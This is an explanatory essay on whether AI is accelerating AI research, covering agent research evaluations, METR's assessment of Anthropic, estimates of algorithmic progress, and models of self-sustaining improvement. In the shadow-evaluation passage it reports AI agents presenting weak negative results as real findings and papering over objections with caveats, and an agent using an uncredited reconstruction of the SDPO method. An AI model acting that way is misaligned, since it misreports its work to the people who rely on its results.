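Knowing about SDPO didn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the original result. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in getting a new idea to work, in addition to having one, which is surprising given how well agents do at specified experiments. Speeding up a program gives quick and clear feedback, whereas a bad result from a new training method may mean that either the idea or the code is wrong.

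The test covers only one invention, and its standard is demanding. SDPO is a published success, chosen from all the methods people have tried, including many that failed. A human researcher given the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything comparable, but the test did not include one. Selection works against the models here, whereas it worked in their favour in the 129 sessions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a whole research project instead of one method. Some developers had already submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and a few were accepted. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would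 be rejected if reviewed again.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the original authors review the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional GPU credit and full web access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

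The agents started well, with ideas close to the original authors' ideas. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. By the end, they had spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

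Bias among the human reviewers probably doesn't explain the rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were already visible during the work, when the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

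Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have since come out. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

Agents can find better methods when each attempt gets a quick and reliable score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of training steps that a 124-million-parameter language model needs to reach a set loss. The agents started from a tuned baseline that takes 3,290 steps, and knew only that a better method existed. The successful changes were mostly to the optimiser, such as limits on the size of its updates. Kirgis and colleagues cite this work as one of several cases in which agents beat expert human performance. The agents changed the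 method in the inner loop, but people supplied the outer loop's evaluator. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence.

### The effect on progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research even when it does none of it alone. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat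 lower, since developers often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another Claude model did the judging. When an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. But the company found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so writing eight times as much code doesn't produce models eight times as fast, and the overall effect has to be measured in the models themselves.

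METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research at a company. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team examined internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

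The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives most of the results in the table.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
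|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval allows for random scatter in the scores, assuming that the method of analysis is right. The wider range comes from changing the method, and its lower end of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up. The evidence therefore favours a real acceleration, but its size is quite uncertain. AECI covers tasks whose answers a program can check, so it is also weak evidence about messier work.

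Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its acceleration look too large because the estimate is a ratio. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real progress. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right. The gap could also be partly real, if AI has sped up work at Anthropic more than elsewhere.

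Progress may have sped up steadily, jumped once, or done both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR's scores for unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits it well. The difference matters because a jump may be a one-off gain from moving to a larger model, while a faster trend suggests that something about the research itself has changed.

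### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80%. For example, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's contribution, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some respondents put the speed-up from AI as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

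Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so the redactions are unlikely to have reversed the conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's reading of data that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant. This seems fair, because METR's team had seen the redacted material and its estimate is much lower than the highest guesses from Anthropic's staff.

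A doubled pace is compatible with agents that can't produce a publishable paper, because the two findings concern different arrangements. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. At Anthropic, people still chose most directions and judged the results, while agents did the coding and ran the experiments. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic argues, faster execution alone could make a large difference. This would be recursive self-improvement in the broad sense used here, because each model helps produce the next, but it falls well short of a system that designs its successor without human help.

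Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In this model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier pace (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). If compute keeps growing as before, efficiency must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

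Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is roughly four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. All of these figures depend on how much of the earlier progress came from better methods. If methods had supplied only a quarter of it, they would have to improve five times as fast to double the overall pace, which would take 25 times the labour.

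## How much past progress came from resources and how much from ideas

Researchers usually estimate the contribution of better methods by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result, then comparing the saving with the growth in compute over the same period.

Suppose a laboratory trains with four times as much compute as it did a year ago, and its methods now need only a third of the compute for any given result. The new model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute. Researchers call this product effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, their shares come from logarithms:

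compute: ln 4 / ln 12 = 56%

better methods: ln 3 / ln 12 = 44%

The split between resources and ideas depends heavily on how fast each grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency accounts for 41% of the progress and a tenfold gain accounts for 59%. Researchers have published estimates of both threefold and tenfold gains.

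### Estimates from published models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They changed the scaling law so that a model with N parameters and D training tokens, released in year Y, counts as though it had more of both:

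N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure how fast methods improve. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(a + b) each year. In the preferred fit, a + b was about 0.99, so the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

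*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total gain implied by this work at 22,000-fold, while compute grew about ten-million-fold. Measured logarithmically, better methods supplied 38% of the progress and compute 62%.

The fit treats all models released at the same time as equally efficient, although some laboratories have much better methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can distort the result. The fit gave dataset size an exponent of only about 0.04, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent, which comes from experiments with a fixed method, is 0.37. If a fit understates the benefit of extra data, some of the gains from that data will appear to be progress over time. Whitfill's first estimate is that the rate of progress was overstated about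 ninefold, so the corrected figure would be about 1.1 times a year instead of 2.7.

An improvement of only 1.1 times a year seems too low. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods reduced the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At 1.1 times a year, the reduction would have been only about twofold.

### Why newer estimates are higher

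Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining. Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The highest estimate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to match a capability level that others had already reached.

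| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5–64 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2–50 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 times | 2–50 times |
| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 60 times | – |

The first range uses updated data and is wider than the original paper's. Estimates that cover more of the training process aren't always higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by Whitfill and others of only 3.5 times a year for the whole process.

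Part of the spread in estimates is noise, because companies rarely publish their training compute and so a trend line may rest on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair to a full year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. An estimate that counts only the small model's training will show a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, even though the small model could not have existed without the large one. Distillation also helps explain why prices fall even faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in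 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines in the price of a fixed level of capability by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and attributes them partly to cheaper hardware and to developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

Ho finds a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply about a millionfold gain between them, yet both are transformers with broadly similar designs. Ho thinks the likely explanations are better training data and ideas whose benefits grow with compute.

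### Better data

Patel and Han tested the first explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

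When Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two benefits evidently overlap in part. The result also depends on the benchmarks, since different text would help on a coding test.

Better data can come from more resources or from better methods. Collecting more text adds a resource, but most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl. To build the newest, developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. That is a change in method, so counting all data as a resource would understate how much ideas contributed.

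### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The move from LSTMs to transformers shows why the split between ideas and compute is hard to define. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted their losses to the training compute C:

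LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

A tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of an LSTM's loss above the floor of 1.9 by 14%, and a transformer's by 19%, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the higher of two losses that Gundlach and colleagues compared, and 29 times as much to reach the lower.

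Suppose a laboratory replaces an LSTM with a transformer and raises its compute 27-fold, about what a transformer needs to get from the first of these losses to the second. An LSTM would need 27 × 29, or about 780 times, the original compute to match the result. If the laboratory switches first, the switch is worth a factor of 7.9 and the extra compute a factor of 99. If it adds compute first, the compute is worth a factor of 27 and the switch a factor of 29. The idea's share of the total gain, on a log scale, is 31% in the first case and 51% in the second, although both cases start and end with the same models. Some studies average over the possible orders, which gives a single number but doesn't remove the overlap.

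Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The first two depend on scale. The total gain works out to about 2.1 times a year since 2012. For small models, the gain may have been only 20-fold over a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research with somewhat higher figures of 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 for small models.

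Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer training ever larger versions of one mixture-of-experts design. The models would seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no yearly gain over ordinary transformers, because they would always be twice as efficient as those.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also found that some advances depend on scale. These advances, all changes to the attention mechanism, had no effect or slightly reduced performance in the paper's small model.

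The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁷. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves anchored to a measured loss. Over 11 years, that range is still only 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Developers have also spent far more effort on learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The direction of the result seems more certain than its size, since the transformer's advantage grew within the range they measured.

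### Leading models and cheaper ones

The contribution of ideas also depends on which models one compares. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. From Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their comparison, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late one, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

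This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already stronger and much larger than Llama 2. If compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, it rose 25-fold in two years. With the same 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, compute would then account for about 61% of the progress.

Ideas mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the fall about equally to company-specific techniques and shared progress. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. The differences may reflect specialisation as well as better methods, because a model tuned for the kinds of question in MMLU-Pro will look efficient on that test.

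### What ideas cost

Finding better methods takes compute too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

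The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of investor documents and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. The guess makes little difference, since spreading them over three would make the share about 8%. More importantly, the figures measure money rather than operations. Experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

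Individual ideas can take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the experiments in the original paper. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics processors, while training Grok 4 took about ten million times as many. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of these required many processors. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

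However, Barnett found that the compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

Research budgets can be large even when individual ideas cost little. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. If 20 ideas look equally promising in small models and only one works in a large one, a laboratory may have to run 20 large tests to find it.

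### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing compute, especially search and learning, have been the most effective in the long run. Researchers have often built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a more general method with more compute overtakes it. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

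AlphaZero fits this pattern well, since it overtook Stockfish, a chess program that contained a lot of human chess knowledge. The dominant role of compute in leading language models also fits.

But someone had to invent the methods that make use of compute. LSTMs are also a general learning method that improves with more compute, yet Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer who kept using them would have needed 352 times as much compute in 2023 to match an early transformer. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is more than three and a half years of growth.

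Efficiency estimates can understate the value of such inventions. Patel and Han argue that better model designs contributed mainly by making it possible to use more compute. As models grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Comparing two small runs doesn't measure the benefit of fixing these problems, because both finish anyway.

This reply is largely compatible with Sutton's essay, since he recommends looking for methods that scale. It is a stronger objection to a looser reading of the essay, in which progress came from compute and ideas hardly mattered. Patel and Han's data result is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view, because the largest gains in their experiments came from careful selection of text, which draws partly on human judgement. They suspect that selection matters less in larger models, which have the capacity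 to learn from worse text as well. That would fit Sutton's pattern, but their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, too few to test it.

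## When improvements feed back strongly enough to sustain themselves

Human researchers found most of the better methods behind past progress in AI. If AI systems do more of this research, each gain in efficiency can speed up the search for the next one. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so the search also gets harder. Progress keeps speeding up only if the gains speed up the search by more than the added difficulty slows it.

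Cunningham and colleagues model this balance in stages. They start without AI researchers, using a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a common version of it, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^d

The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, so a 1% rise in efficiency changes the speed of discovery by d%.

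Suppose efficiency doubles while labour stays the same. The speed of discovery must also double for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If d is 0.4, the speed of discovery rises only by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a third. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers.

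### The loop through capability

The next stage adds AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and also speeds up research. Training compute stays fixed for now. Efficiency then affects discovery directly, through d, and indirectly, by raising capability. The strength of the indirect loop is the product of its two elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself when

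d + (elasticity of discovery to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

In an invented example, d is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1%, the total is 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.9, so discovery doesn't keep up with efficiency and growth slows. If each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1.3%, the total is 0.4 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 1.05, and growth accelerates. The table shows how long efficiency would take to double ten times if the first doubling took a year.

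| Total elasticity | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (direct effect only) | 1 year | 42 years | 122 years |
| 0.9 | 1 year | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 1.05 | 1 year | 0.7 years | 8.6 years |

Feedback can therefore speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. At 0.9, growth slows over time, but ten doublings still take 14 years instead of 122. It would also be hard to tell early on whether a real system was above or below the threshold, because the second doubling takes 1.07 years at 0.9 and 0.97 years at 1.05.

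If the total stayed at 1.05 forever, the doubling times would add up to about 29 years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition because it can stop after a few doublings. It must stop eventually because computation has physical limits.

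Efficiency could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy, because the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms. AI systems might become very good at optimising training code, where a program can check the result, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or is hard to check.

### Full automation

In this model, Good's intelligence explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research. If a fixed stock of computers runs all the researchers, and their number rises in proportion to efficiency, then A replaces L in the formula and the total elasticity is d + λ. With d at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress slows. Conversely, progress can start to accelerate while people still do part of the work if the other elasticities are large enough.

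Economists often write the condition for improvements to sustain themselves under full automation as r = λ/(1 − d) > 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes from historical growth in software and research staff that r probably exceeds 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1.

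Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But they use a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of discovery. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the more important uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1.

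Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the same period, and some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops the assumption of full automation. In its model, AI can perform a growing share of research tasks, and each task takes less and less compute to run. Improvement sustains itself only if both trends are fast enough. If compute per task falls but people must still do some tasks, those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI takes on more tasks but compute per task doesn't fall, the same computers have to handle more work.

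The paper estimates that running efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, so running efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. When the paper varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. The ranges are partly a matter of judgement, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. None of the trials in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

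### Bottlenecks and temporary spurts

Elasticities can fall as progress continues, usually because research needs something that isn't growing as fast. If agents can run experiments but people still choose which to run, human judgement becomes the limit. Data can also be a limit. Better filtering of web text may give only a one-time gain, although AI systems could help build new training tasks. Chan and colleagues expect the constraint to be looser in AI research, where agents can test changes quickly, than in fields such as biology that rely on slow experiments.

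AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose training requires two processes that each cost one unit, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, a saving of 45%. Even making it free would save only 50%.

The feedback weakens long before the cost of the improved process reaches zero. When costs add up like this, the elasticity of overall efficiency to one process equals that process's share of the total cost. That share falls from a half to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, after the tenfold improvement. The loop through that process is then less than a fifth as strong as it was, so acceleration stops unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Acceleration can also stop because a process nears its own limit. If code uses 50% of a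 processor's capacity, better code can run at most twice as fast.

METR found something like this when it paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns from human work fell much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about where newer agents would level off.

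### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

If compute for experiments is scarce, a million AI researchers might design experiments so good that they need only a few, or they might spend most of their time waiting for processors. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between compute and labour when their relative prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a growing supply of AI labour can keep raising research output even if compute is fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits research output however much labour is added. Acceleration then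 requires d alone to exceed 1. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. They fitted two versions of the model:

| What research needs besides labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
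| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Strong complements |

The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. An operation costs far less than it did in 2014, while an experiment close to the size of the largest model costs far more.

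Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the version with large experiments, which partly explains the close fit. That version also treats the number of large experiments a firm could run as constant for a decade. In the version with plain compute, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

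The disagreement is about whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. Scaling laws suggest that they often do, but small tests can miss ideas like mixture of experts. If laboratories need experiments near full size, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. A laboratory could keep its largest model at the same level of capability for a while and use the saved compute for more experiments.

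### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close current AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They combine labour, AI systems and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition as a product:

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The calculation assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark score that Anthropic's AECI is based on. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, or about 6.5 points for each unit increase in its natural logarithm. The calculation also assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

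If doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points of capability, then improvement sustains itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

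This doesn't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining today. The 9% is an average, and the gain per point appears to be rising. If the last eight of the 16 points had supplied the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and making people four times as productive wouldn't quadruple research effort, because effort also includes compute. The data also don't match, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8.

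The threshold is at least as uncertain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all training, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. If research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Faster growth in effort is plausible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

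Spending data offer another way to estimate how strongly effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, this response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by a factor for how much quality is worth relative to quantity. Researchers estimated in 2023 that this factor was between 0.15 and 0.3, though it may have changed since. Even at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend more than half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, they could not reach it. No laboratory has published the share it spends on running AI systems.

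The calibration also assumes that better algorithms keep working when training compute stops growing. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so later improvements might do little for a model of fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their compute was growing. With fixed compute, they might look for different methods.

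In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues go further and judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The direction seems right, since AI's contribution to research has clearly grown. But reasonable changes to a single input can move the result from one side of the threshold to the other, so the calibration is more useful for showing what laboratories should measure than for estimating when an acceleration would begin.

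### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking whether one small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. The measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability would raise research productivity if every useful contribution reached the next system, and χ is the fraction of useful contributions that do. The symbol σ, redefined here, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

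The earlier numbers fit nearly the same form. Dividing the strength of the capability loop by 1 − d gives 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the example that fades and 0.65/0.6 = 1.08 for the one that accelerates. Burtsev's formula gives the same values if a is 2, σ is 1.2 and χ rises from 0.5 to 0.65. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold with the same models by getting more of their useful work through review and into the next system. This would matter at a company such as Anthropic, where code review had become a bottleneck.

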